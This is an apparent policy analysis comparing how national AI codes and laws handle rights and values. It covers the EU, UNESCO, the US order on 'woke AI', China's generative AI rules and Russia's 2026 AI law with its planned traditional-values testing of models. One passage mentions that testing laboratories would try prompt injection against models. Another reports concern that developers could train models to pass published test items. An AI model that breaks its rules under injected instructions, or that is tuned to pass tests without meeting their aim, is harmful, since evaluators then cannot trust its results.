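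But the two passages protect different things. Cultures can remain diverse while each puts heavy pressure on its own members, and free individuals can abandon a custom until it disappears. The Recommendation does not settle which loss is worse, so states that stress heritage and states that stress personal choice can both quote it accurately.

### Protecting a procedure and protecting an outcome

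Supporters of rights-centred codes have a good answer to the charge that these codes simply preserve a different social order. Elections, independent courts and open debate are procedures by which people can change their institutions, while a state religion, a ruling party or a particular form of family is an outcome that people might choose or reject. The losers of an election can try again if a clause protects elections, but not if it protects the ruling party.

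The difference affects how a developer would train a model. Suppose someone in a monarchy asks a chatbot how the country could become a republic. A developer who aims to protect the procedure would train the model to explain how the constitution can change and to give the arguments on each side, which would make it equally useful to monarchists and republicans. A developer who aims to protect the monarchy would train it to defend the crown or avoid the question.

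The wording of the texts partly supports this. Article 5 of the Convention does not specify a preferred election result or an opinion that people should form. The Chinese Norms, by contrast, include a duty to comply with "national or regional ethics". Those ethics can change, but a model that complies with them is of little help to people who want to change them. The Russian provision on the foundations of nations calls for developers only to take them into account, so it protects an outcome more weakly than the Chinese duty does.

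However, rights-centred codes protect outcomes too. If dignity is absolute, no vote may remove it. The Commission's 2019 paper describes European societies as ones in which tolerance, solidarity and equality prevail, though a party could lawfully campaign for less solidarity. The drafters of the AI Act and UNESCO's text also chose outcomes they wanted, such as protecting the environment and endangered languages. One reply is that certain outcomes keep the procedures working, since people who fear arrest for their opinions cannot debate freely and a group without equal rights cannot compete fairly for votes. This is a fairly good argument for protecting free speech, equality before the law and independent courts, but it does not extend to solidarity or a healthy environment, which people may value for good reasons that have little to do with keeping institutions open to change.

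A procedure can also conflict with itself. If a party wins an election after promising to let ministers dismiss judges, and an official asks a model to draft the law, respect for the vote is a reason to help, while Article 5's concern for judicial independence is a reason to refuse. Either answer a developer builds in rests on a substantive view about what democracy needs, which many elected governments would dispute.

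The Convention leaves much of the balancing to national authorities and exempts national security, so a government could keep the form of elections while using AI to monitor its opponents. Conversely, codes that name national values can contain real procedural protections, such as the right in the Chinese Norms to leave an AI service.

The distinction works better for reading individual clauses than for sorting countries. Clauses differ most revealingly in whether they leave people free to argue against them. The Convention's articles on public debate and amendment protect that freedom fairly well, but a duty to follow prevailing ethics protects it badly. Whether procedures deserve this priority over tradition is a philosophical dispute that belongs with the question of whether a state's code makes a good alignment target.

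### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets conditions for the language models that US federal agencies buy. It does not regulate the models that companies sell to the public.

The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

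Nearly everyone would accept much of this. A clerk who asks a government chatbot about a historical event needs the facts, and a duty to disclose built-in judgments protects a user's ability to form an opinion, as does Article 5 of the Convention. But the order names only one ideology. Its description of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of research as well as political slogans. A model that treated systemic racism as an established fact would clearly be at risk under the order. The general wording of the neutrality principle would also cover a model that treated it as a myth, but the order gives no such example, and a cautious vendor will pay most attention to the example it does give.

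The answers to the six questions are mixed here. The order protects accurate and impartial information for the government and the people who rely on it. Only the agency that buys a model can invoke the principles, through its contract, and the same agency decides whether the model complies. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, without handing over the model's weights. The order gives citizens no right to complain if they think a federal chatbot is biased. A later president can revoke or revise it with a signature, and can also reverse its direction by naming a different dogma as the example.

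The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. It instructs agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable use policies and model cards, which summarise how a developer built and tested a model. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. These requirements mostly concern documentation rather than examination of a model's opinions.

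Like Russia's AI law, the US rules use the state's buying power to influence the values in a model. Russia wants models to be consistent with traditional values, while the US order requires them to be free of hidden ideology. Neutrality is still a value, because someone must decide which statements are facts, which are contested and which are dogma, and the order leaves that decision to the customer.

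### Rights joined to a national ideology or culture

Other states put individual rights and national values in the same text, often in the same sentence. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam do so openly, Indonesia by citing an ideology and the other two by citing culture.

Indonesia's 2020 national AI strategy calls for AI ethics that conform to Pancasila, the state ideology. Pancasila's five principles are belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by deliberation, and social justice. The fourth principle is about how people should reach decisions, so an ideology can contain a procedure. The first principle prescribes an outcome, and Indonesians have argued about its meaning since 1945, when the founders removed a phrase obliging Muslims to follow Islamic law.

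A chatbot's answer could depend on which principle its company applies. Suppose a user has stopped believing in God and asks how to tell their family. The principle of humanity supports patient and practical help. The principle of belief in one God might lead a cautious company to steer the user back to religion, and national unity might lead it to avoid the subject. Because the strategy is a plan rather than a law, companies have considerable freedom to choose among these principles, and users have no obvious way to object.

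Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, published AI ethics principles in 2023. Most of them, including fairness, privacy, reliability, transparency and accountability, are familiar from European documents. The principle called "humanity" is based on both fundamental human rights and cultural values, without ranking them. The principles are guidance, and SDAIA both interprets them and promotes AI. The most important text for interpreting the combination of rights and cultural values is the Basic Law of 1992, which serves as the kingdom's constitution and commits the state to protect human rights in accordance with Islamic law. A Saudi official could therefore reasonably treat cultural values as defining human rights, even though the two would seem equal to someone who had read only the AI principles.

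Vietnam has gone further and put the combination into binding law. Its National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law's basic principles are human-centred and cover human rights and privacy alongside national interests and national security. They also require respect for ethical standards and Vietnamese cultural values. As in the Saudi text, "cultural values" is ambiguous. It could mean respect for elders and ancestral customs, or whatever the Communist Party promotes as national culture, and the authorities who apply the law will largely decide which.

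All three texts put rights next to a national value and, like the Russian code, give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. This omission is not necessarily meant to mislead. Drafters often choose open wording because they disagree with each other, and most users' questions never raise the conflict. But in a dispute, open wording favours whoever has the power to interpret it, and users do not have that power in any of the three countries.

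National values can also serve individuals. A Vietnamese user may well want a model that can advise on how to address an older relative, and would be poorly served by one that gives advice based on Californian norms, even in fluent Vietnamese. Problems arise when the user wants something else and the model treats the national value as an instruction rather than as information about the user's surroundings.

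### How Chinese and European AI ethics have compared

Comparisons of China and the EU usually treat the two as opposites. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021), an early and influential comparison, examines China's eight Governance Principles of 2019 alongside the EU's seven requirements. Earlier surveys of ethics codes had found broad agreement around the world. One identified eight common themes in 36 prominent documents and described an emerging "normative core". Fung and Etienne doubted this agreement, arguing that people from different cultures can accept the same word and still mean different things by it.

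Privacy is their best example. European texts protect personal data from both companies and the state, whereas the Chinese principles don't restrict the state's access, a gap that MERICS also found in China's data rules. On fairness, the EU document focuses on people who might face discrimination because of their gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese one focuses on upgrading all industries, reducing regional disparities and preventing data monopolies.

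Fung and Etienne also compared how strict the wording was. The European text says AI "must be fair", whereas the Chinese one asks developers to remove prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The EU requires transparency, while China asks for continuous improvement in it. Fung's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* makes the same point about safety, where the Chinese principles call for continuous improvement and the European ones for a fallback plan. Fung and Etienne saw this as a contrast between promotion and prohibition, with Chinese principles giving AI a direction and European ones setting limits on it. They traced the Chinese approach to Confucian trust in virtuous government, and the European approach to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarian rule.

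Their observations about wording are more convincing than their explanation. Japan, which they discuss, has a partly Confucian heritage but low trust in government, and its people are still fairly optimistic about AI. This suggests that Confucian culture does not by itself produce trust in the state, and that acceptance of AI does not depend on such trust. They also cite a finding that 51% of advanced democracies use AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. A country whose code protects people from the state may therefore still surveil them extensively. Their claim that Chinese citizens readily accept official access to their data is hard to reconcile with the survey cited by MERICS, in which most respondents worried about facial recognition.

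Later events have weakened the contrast between promotion and prohibition. China's 2023 measures on generative AI ban certain content outright, and the Council of Europe's treaty allows states to adjust their measures to the risk. Part of the difference Fung and Etienne found may have come from comparing a short list of principles with a much longer set of guidelines. They concluded that the two codes were complementary and that governments should adopt them together. This could work for reliability or safety testing, but it would not work for privacy as they describe it, because a person's data are either open to the state or protected from it.

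Official codes are also a poor guide to what a country's scholars think. *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, examined 1,442 journal articles from 2015 to 2024. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 844 of them in Chinese, and researchers at EU institutions wrote 598 in English. Jiang used the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each full article discussed each of 29 topics, and measured attention to a topic by the share of articles marked as discussing it.

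Chinese and European scholars both treated human autonomy and privacy as leading concerns, and both favoured ethical standards and responsible use as remedies. Chinese scholars wrote more about security and about AI escaping human control, while European scholars wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusion. Chinese scholars' attention to transparency, privacy and fairness also grew between 2015–2019 and 2020–2024, but they used the phrase "human rights" less often than they discussed these topics. Jiang suggests this is because the phrase is politically sensitive. If so, some Chinese scholars may be discussing the substance of rights under other names, and searching only for the phrase would overstate the difference between the two groups.

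The remedies are harder to reconcile with the usual account. Chinese scholars wrote more about legislation, and Europeans more about human oversight and ethical product design. Jiang, citing Fung and Etienne, attributes the Chinese interest in law to trust in a virtuous government. This explanation is weak, because Fung and Etienne had used the same trust to explain why Chinese principles contain so few binding rules.

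Several features of the method also call for caution:

- Social scientists wrote about 84% of the Chinese articles and only 45% of the European ones. Some of the apparent difference between regions could be a difference between disciplines.
- Only 23 of the European articles date from before 2020, so the European trends over time have a very thin base.
- Jiang checked the model against 78 articles labelled by hand. It reached the chosen standard of accuracy in 72.8% of the combinations of topic and group. It did worst on recent Chinese social science, which makes up two-thirds of the Chinese articles.
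- The correction for errors was crude. Because each answer was a one or a zero, multiplying it by an accuracy rate and rounding either left a topic unchanged in a group of articles or removed it from that group entirely.

Jiang acknowledges that the model tended to give too many positive answers, and dropped the three least reliable topics. The shared concern with privacy and autonomy is plausible and matches the official codes, but the finer rankings deserve less confidence. The thesis also measures attention to a topic rather than opinions about it, so a scholar who writes about security may be defending the state's use of the word or criticising it.

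### Where the codes lie

Few codes fit entirely into one group. The table lists the rights and procedures that each text protects separately from the values and arrangements that it treats as settled. Every text has entries in both columns, but similar entries can differ greatly in weight. For example, a right protects people more if they can take a claim to an independent court than if only the code's drafters interpret it.

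| Text | Legal force | Rights and procedures it protects | Values and arrangements it treats as settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Ethics Guidelines | Voluntary | Informed choice, human oversight, redress | Human dignity; social and environmental wellbeing |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Fundamental rights, elections, courts, complaints | Health, safety and environmental protection |
| Council of Europe Convention | Treaty, not in force by October 2026 | Independent courts, separation of powers, public debate | "Shared values" of human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
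| UNESCO Recommendation | Non-binding | Human rights; choice of belief and lifestyle | Cultural heritage and diversity |
| US executive order 14319 | Terms of federal contracts | Accurate information, disclosure of built-in judgments | Rejection of DEI as a dogma |
| Indonesia's AI strategy | Government plan | Deliberative democracy, as part of Pancasila | Belief in one God, national unity, social justice |
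| Saudi AI ethics principles | Guidance | Fundamental human rights | Cultural values |
| Vietnam's AI law | Binding law | Human rights and privacy | National interests and security; Vietnamese cultural values |
| Russia's AI Ethics Code | Voluntary | Human rights as the "greatest value"; autonomy | Traditions and foundations of nations, peoples and groups |
| China's Ethical Norms | Norms without stated penalties | Consent, the right to leave a service, limits on officials | National or regional ethics; priority of the public interest |

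## How a value clause becomes a legal condition

Since publishing their ethics codes in 2021, Russia and China have written values into binding rules. China bars companies that don't satisfy its rules from offering chatbots to the public. Russia lets a company that fails its check on values keep selling its model, but the company gets no state support and, from March 2027, may lose some customers.

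### China's rules on public services

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the country's internet, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services jointly with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses these services to uphold core socialist values. It then lists content that the services must not generate, starting with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The list also covers harm to national security or the country's image, separatism, damage to social stability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful false information.

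The twelve official core socialist values include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality. A developer could defend very different answers by citing different values, so the prohibitions give more practical guidance. But a regulator who dislikes an answer can still object that it fails to uphold the values, even if it breaks no specific prohibition.

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A bank can therefore run a model for its own analysts without having to comply with Article 4, although China's other laws still apply.

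The CAC's stricter draft of April 2023 had no such exemption and required every public service to undergo a security assessment before launch. It also required generated content to be true and accurate, gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced prohibited content, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The July text limits the assessment to certain services and requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It has no three-month deadline and sets no fines of its own.

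The regulators did not soften the values clause in the same way. They changed the draft's wording that content should "reflect" core socialist values to a requirement that services must "uphold" them. They dropped a catch-all from the list of prohibited content, covering anything that might disrupt the economic or social order, but added harm to the country's image and to social stability. They seem to have given way mainly where the draft asked for something no developer could deliver, such as a language model that is always accurate, or where it would have slowed the industry.

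The security assessment now applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. Their providers must also file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Rules from 2018 list forums, chat groups and short-video services as examples, so a general chatbot may well be covered. A tool that removes the background from photographs is less likely to be. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

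After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators can suspend a service in serious cases and impose penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. But the requirement to file before launch probably influences developers more than these penalties do, because a company that can't complete the filing can't launch its product.

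### Companion chatbots and traditional culture

China's rules on human-like AI also deal with what goes into a model. They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the CAC opened a consultation on the rules on 27 December 2025 and adopted them with four other authorities on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July.

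Under the December draft, providers would have to train on data sets that conform to core socialist values and reflect "fine traditional Chinese culture". The 2023 Measures call for training data that are lawful, accurate and diverse, and they control values mainly through the model's output. A duty to train on approved culture affects the model more deeply than a filter on its answers. The draft also called for diverse data, so it would not require developers to exclude all other material. But if the 24-year-old who wants to leave home confided in a companion app that followed this rule, the app would probably have been trained on a great deal of text about duty to one's parents.

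Other parts of the draft protected users from the product. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. The CAC changed its 2023 draft substantially before adopting it, so providers should check these provisions against the April text before relying on them.

### Ethics review of Chinese AI projects

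On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI, effective the same day. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. Of the three sets of rules, these measures come closest to turning the 2021 Ethical Norms into a procedure. They cover research and development in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development, so they can apply to a project that never reaches the public.

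The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources, the intended users and the ethical risks. At least five committee members, including experts in technology, ethics and law, meet to discuss it. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal, and the appeal goes to the body that made the decision. Committees generally check approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

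The committee examines human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. These six criteria do not mention core socialist values or tradition, and a European reviewer would find most of them familiar. The state has more influence through its choice of reviewers. An annex lists three kinds of development that also need review by experts whom the authorities organise, including models able to influence "public opinion, social mobilization, and social consciousness". Russia's ethics code only recommends forecasting how AI might change a society's values, whereas in China a project that could change them may need approval from a government-organised panel.

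Most public chatbots may be exempt from this extra review. Article 26 lets a project skip it if a filing or approval procedure for generative AI already covers ethical requirements. None of the translated articles requires companies to submit proof of ethical review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says in its commentary that they must. Article 26 seems intended instead to spare companies a second check. Anyone who violates the measures faces penalties under existing laws, and the industry ministry interprets the text with other departments.

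### How Russia's draft became narrower

Russia's digital ministry published its first draft of an AI law on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft covered the whole sector and would have taken effect in September 2027. *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a guide by the law firm BGP Litigation, lists seven principles in the draft, including the primacy of human rights and the consideration of traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. The draft also gave people affected by an automated decision the right to an explanation and a human review.

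The draft would have created a register of "trusted" models, the only ones state bodies and state corporations could have used in government information systems and important critical infrastructure. To enter the register, a model had to meet security requirements set by two federal agencies, process data only in Russia and satisfy the relevant sector's quality standards. BGP lists no condition about values for trusted models, or for sovereign and national models, which shared one set of requirements in this version. Only Russian citizens and companies could develop sovereign and national models and assemble their training data, and they had to do all of this work in Russia.

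Lawyers, companies and even organisations linked to the government attacked the draft. Kuteynikov and Popovets write in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026) that several interest groups seemed to have drafted separate parts of it, and that it gave officials many new powers without solving any of the industry's legal problems. A presidential council on civil law objected that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright (Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In May the government removed the limits on training data but kept all three categories of model (National Capital, *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

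The bill that reached parliament on 25 June had only 13 articles and a new title about supporting AI development. The drafters had removed the trusted category, the rules on liability and a ban on cross-border AI. They had also made labels on AI content optional (www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"*, 2026). The government's newspaper acknowledged that the changes favoured developers, especially commercial companies (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Григоренко: Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ*, 2026).

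Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* reports that the value clause remained in the final law, although it had drawn questions. In BGP's account of the March draft, traditional values appear only as a principle. The final law keeps a principle of "consideration and respect" for them but also requires sovereign and national models to comply with them, a much stricter standard than the ethics code's "take into account".

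A plausible explanation is that the companies received another regulatory gift of the kind Papyshev and Yarime described, with principles instead of concrete rules. They avoided the most expensive duties, and the right to an explanation disappeared with the rest of the comprehensive draft. But this time the remaining value clause has financial consequences.

The State Duma held the first reading on 7 July and the second and third on 8 July. The upper house approved the law on 17 July, as Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September.

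### The threshold of one billion parameters

The law applies to large foundation models, which it defines as models that perform intellectual tasks at roughly a human level or better, serve as a basis for other software, handle a wide range of tasks and contain at least 1 billion parameters (mostly weights). *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples.

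One billion parameters is a low threshold. At two bytes each, they take up about two gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Denuo notes that businesses already use models with 3 billion parameters and more. Kuteynikov and Popovets call the threshold relatively crude and compare it with the EU's guidelines, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. Under those guidelines, 10²³ operations are a sign of a general-purpose model, and more than 10²⁵ create a presumption of systemic risk. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in ability if one was trained for much longer or on better data. However, anyone who holds the weights can count the parameters, while outsiders usually have to estimate the computation.

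The threshold also leaves out systems that can do harm. *ИИ закон писан* (Chernovol, 2026), an analysis for the Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research centre, mentions a bank's system for rating borrowers and a factory's system for spotting defects. Both are too small and specialised to fall under the law, although their mistakes could deprive people of property or put unsafe goods on sale. This gap is serious in a safety law but matters less in a law about values, because a credit-scoring system, unlike a general chatbot, does not discuss religion or marriage.

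### What sovereign and national status require and bring

Article 6 creates the two statuses, and a developer may seek either one or neither.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Russian company under majority Russian control | Same |
| Development | The developer carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The developer controls the essential characteristics; it may use foreign components under an open licence |
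| Data centres | In Russia and Russian-owned | Same |
| Values | Confirmed compliance with Russian law and traditional values | Same |

Majority control means more than half of the votes, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The votes must belong to the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no foreign citizenship. In June, an industry source told the news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model would qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national, Meduza reports.

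Much Russian AI is built on Chinese models, and the national status allows for this. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex made YandexGPT 5 Pro with weights from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and that T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. Sber says it trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modelled the design on DeepSeek. A model built on weights that a company trained under China's rules could therefore receive a Russian certificate of compliance with traditional values.

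Developers may also train both kinds of model on foreign data, as Chernovol points out, whereas the March draft required Russians to assemble the data in Russia. So the final law focuses less on where a model's values come from than on whether its answers pass. By contrast, the Chinese draft on companion chatbots specified the culture that training data should reflect.

The statuses make developers eligible for financial, property, guarantee and information support, and for data from government systems. Holders may train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is publicly accessible without technical barriers. According to Firm.One's legal analysis, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), developers with either status can also take part in drafting ethical rules for AI and propose changes to state policy. Companies whose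 models have passed a check on traditional values would then help write the standards that later models have to meet.

According to Firm.One, the law's stated purposes for this support are technological independence and the preservation of traditional Russian spiritual and moral values. The law therefore contains a preservation clause in the strict sense, and the clause has a budget. In return for the support, status holders must take security measures, set operating rules for their models and keep technical documentation.

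### Reserved uses and the transition to 2032

From 1 March 2027 the government may specify cases in which organisations can use only sovereign or national models. The aim is to protect sensitive areas such as government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in June that such models would be used first in important critical infrastructure, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be longer. Because the government draws up the list, it could presumably add schools or hospitals without going back to parliament.

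Organisations that already use another model on 1 March 2027 have until 1 September 2032 to replace it, provided they process and store the data in Russia. This gives organisations a reason to install such a model before March 2027. A state agency that installs an open Chinese model on its own servers in February 2027 might keep it for five and a half years, while one that waits until April may have no transition period.

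The law does not ban other models, including foreign ones. A Russian user can still ask DeepSeek for advice on marriage, and a company can still sell a chatbot whose values have never been checked. Thotahewage and Tarasenko note that access to foreign models could shrink indirectly as the government reserves more uses, and that personal data rules still apply to anyone who sends such data abroad.

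The law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). A draft resolution would make the digital ministry the main regulator. In July Chernovol objected that developers could not know in advance whether a model complied with traditional values, and that wide official discretion might encourage corruption. The draft testing rules that TV Rain reported in November would address part of this objection, and the ministry plans to bring them into force on 1 March 2027.

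### Permission in China, reward in Russia

| Rule | In force | Applies to | Wording on values | Main authority | What a developer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Services for the public in mainland China | "Uphold" core socialist values | CAC | The right to offer the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI | 15 July 2026 | Services that imitate a person | In the draft: train on data that reflect core socialist values and traditional culture | CAC | In the draft: the right to offer the service |
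| China's ethics review measures | 3 April 2026 | Research and development with ethical risks | Wellbeing, fairness and other general criteria | Industry ministry, with the science ministry | Approval for the project |
| Russia's AI law | 1 September 2026; duties for status holders from 1 March 2027 | Models with at least 1 billion parameters; the values check only for the two statuses | "Consideration and respect" in general; compliance for the two statuses | Digital ministry, under a draft resolution | Status, state support and reserved uses |

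China makes values a condition for AI services offered to the public and exempts much internal use. Russia applies its conditions first to government systems and infrastructure, not to public chatbots. This fits badly with Putin's complaint about foreign values, because most users encounter AI in public chatbots, and views about the family matter little in a model that monitors a power grid. The rules on ownership and data centres suit infrastructure much better. Kuteynikov and Popovets conclude that the law does more to support and control developers than to manage the risks of AI.

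The Russian mechanism could still affect the public indirectly. Training a large model is expensive, so a company that adapts one to win government contracts may well sell the same model to everyone else. If support also makes that model cheaper or better than its rivals, people will choose it even if the alternatives aren't banned. Whether this happens depends largely on quality, and Kuteynikov and Popovets found Russian models well outside the top ten even on Russian-language rankings.

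Participation is also less voluntary than the law suggests. Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS lead Russian development, and Kuteynikov and Popovets observe that all four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. These companies would find it hard to refuse a check that the president has publicly endorsed. A small developer with private customers could ignore the check and keep its business, unlike a Chinese developer of a public chatbot.

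Both the EU's AI Act and the Chinese rules make access to a market conditional, but the Chinese rules add a political condition. Under the Act, a company must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight before it may sell a high-risk system, and its duties grow with the danger to people's safety and rights. A European company could lawfully offer a chatbot that argued for abolishing the EU if it complied with the Act and with ordinary law, whereas in China a chatbot that argued for ending the socialist system would violate Article 4, however safe and accurate it was.

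## How values are turned into a test for models

Russia's law requires sovereign and national models to comply with traditional values, but nobody can certify a model against a word. An official first has to turn a term such as "patriotism" into questions that a model can pass or fail. This takes six decisions:

1. List the values. Somebody decides that patriotism counts, and whether a patriot may criticise the government.
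2. Write the questions. In an invented example, a 19-year-old engineer asks whether it is unpatriotic to take a better-paid job abroad.
3. Fix the reference answers. The author might accept only answers that encourage the engineer to stay, or any answer that is accurate and doesn't insult the country.
4. Choose a judge. People, a list of keywords or another AI model can compare the answers with the reference.
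5. Set a threshold. A pass mark of 90% tolerates one bad answer in ten.
6. Decide when to retest. Developers update their models often, and a certificate may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

The reference answers probably influence the result most. A model that gives the engineer balanced careers advice fails under the strict reference answer and passes under the looser one.

### The values in decree 809

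Russia has already made the first decision. According to SecurityLab's *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* (2026), officials do not plan a separate list of values for AI because presidential decree 809 already contains one. Putin signed the decree on 9 November 2022. It lists 17 values:

- life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms
- patriotism, civic-mindedness, and service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate
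- high moral ideals, a strong family, constructive labour, and the priority of the spiritual over the material
- humanism, mercy, justice, collectivism, and mutual help and respect
- historical memory and the continuity of generations, and the unity of the peoples of Russia

The list includes human rights, and much of it would be unremarkable in another country's code. But the decree doesn't rank the values, so anyone writing a test would have to decide whether "a strong family" or "rights and freedoms" matters more when the 24-year-old asks about leaving home.

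The decree's warning about a "destructive ideology" gives test authors more concrete material. This ideology includes selfishness, permissiveness, the denial of patriotism and of Russia's positive contribution to world history, and the promotion of "non-traditional sexual relations". A question that tests whether a model denies Russia's contribution to history is easier to write than one that tests for high moral ideals. A test based on the decree might therefore check mainly for forbidden opinions, even though most of the 17 values are stated positively.

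### The scheme discussed in August 2026

Officials and companies discussed a testing procedure in late July and early August at Digital Economy, an organisation that links the IT industry with the government. In the version SecurityLab described, a developer would assess its own model using a common risk-based method, then submit the results with a description of the model's architecture and filters.

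An accredited laboratory would review the company's findings and could run spot checks. Its experts would also try prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in the input to make a model break its rules. The laboratory would send its conclusions to a government commission, but the digital ministry would make the final decision. The ministry would also help draw up the criteria with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and FSTEC, the agency for technical data protection.

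CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reports that officials and companies had agreed that several laboratories could do the testing, rather than one designated organisation. Developers would choose from a list of laboratories that the authorities had approved.

On 13 August, Yandex proposed a national set of test tasks with reference answers, so that officials could compare models by the same criteria. Salov (2026), in *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр*, reports a dispute at the meeting over whether to publish the tasks. The FSB wanted to keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Companies replied that they release new versions every few weeks, and that retesting each version on secret tasks would make this cycle several times longer. A proposed compromise was to publish one set of tasks for preliminary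 checks and keep another secret for certification, with both sets covering the same topics in different words.

The FSB's concern is reasonable, since exam boards keep their papers secret for the same reason. But secrecy does more harm in a test of values than in a mathematics exam, because the public cannot see which opinions the state has marked as wrong. The meeting did not settle who would write the reference answers, though the industry suggested a joint commission of officials, companies and expert organisations.

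### What the November draft changed

The ministry released a package of draft rules for public comment on 27 November. The draft decree on testing, which TV Rain found on the government's website for draft legislation, would assign the work to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with funding from the federal budget. Developers would have to disclose their model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that their servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API, which lets other programs send it questions. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference data, partly by using evaluator models, which are neural networks that grade another model's output.

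| Step | Scheme discussed in August | Drafts published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer tests its own model first | Not mentioned in press accounts |
| Tester | Several accredited laboratories | The Ivannikov Institute |
| Test items | Open, closed or both | Updated and published at most once a year |
| Final decision | The digital ministry | A government commission, after checks by the ministry and the security agencies |
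| Start date | Not settled | 1 March 2027 |

Because one institute tests every model, a developer can't shop around for a lenient laboratory. But the developer also can't get a second opinion, and a mistake in the institute's method would affect every applicant. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the institute as an independent testing laboratory. It may well be independent of the developers, but it is a state institute using state money. Its expertise is in software, so it will presumably need someone else to decide what a good answer about historical memory contains. The press accounts do not name an author for the reference answers.

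The final decision has moved from the ministry to the government's commission on digital development. Kommersant's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) describes a procedure in which the ministry first checks the developer's application against the institute's findings and sends it to the security agencies for approval. A model could therefore pass the test of values and still not receive the status. An open register would list the approved models, though not necessarily their scores.

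The rule on publishing the test items is closer to the companies' position than to the FSB's. It lets developers study the same questions for at least a year, a problem the FSB foresaw.

None of these accounts gives a pass mark. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, predicted on 26 November that Russia would register at least two sovereign models in spring 2027 (Tserkovny 2026, *Шадаев*). The ministry announced the package the next day. A government that already expects particular models to qualify has a reason to set a pass mark they can reach, though Shadayev may have made the prediction only because he knows the leading candidates well.

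### China's question banks and thresholds

China set numerical thresholds earlier. Its national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its tests largely follow TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 with these figures:

| What the test checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Threshold |
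|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
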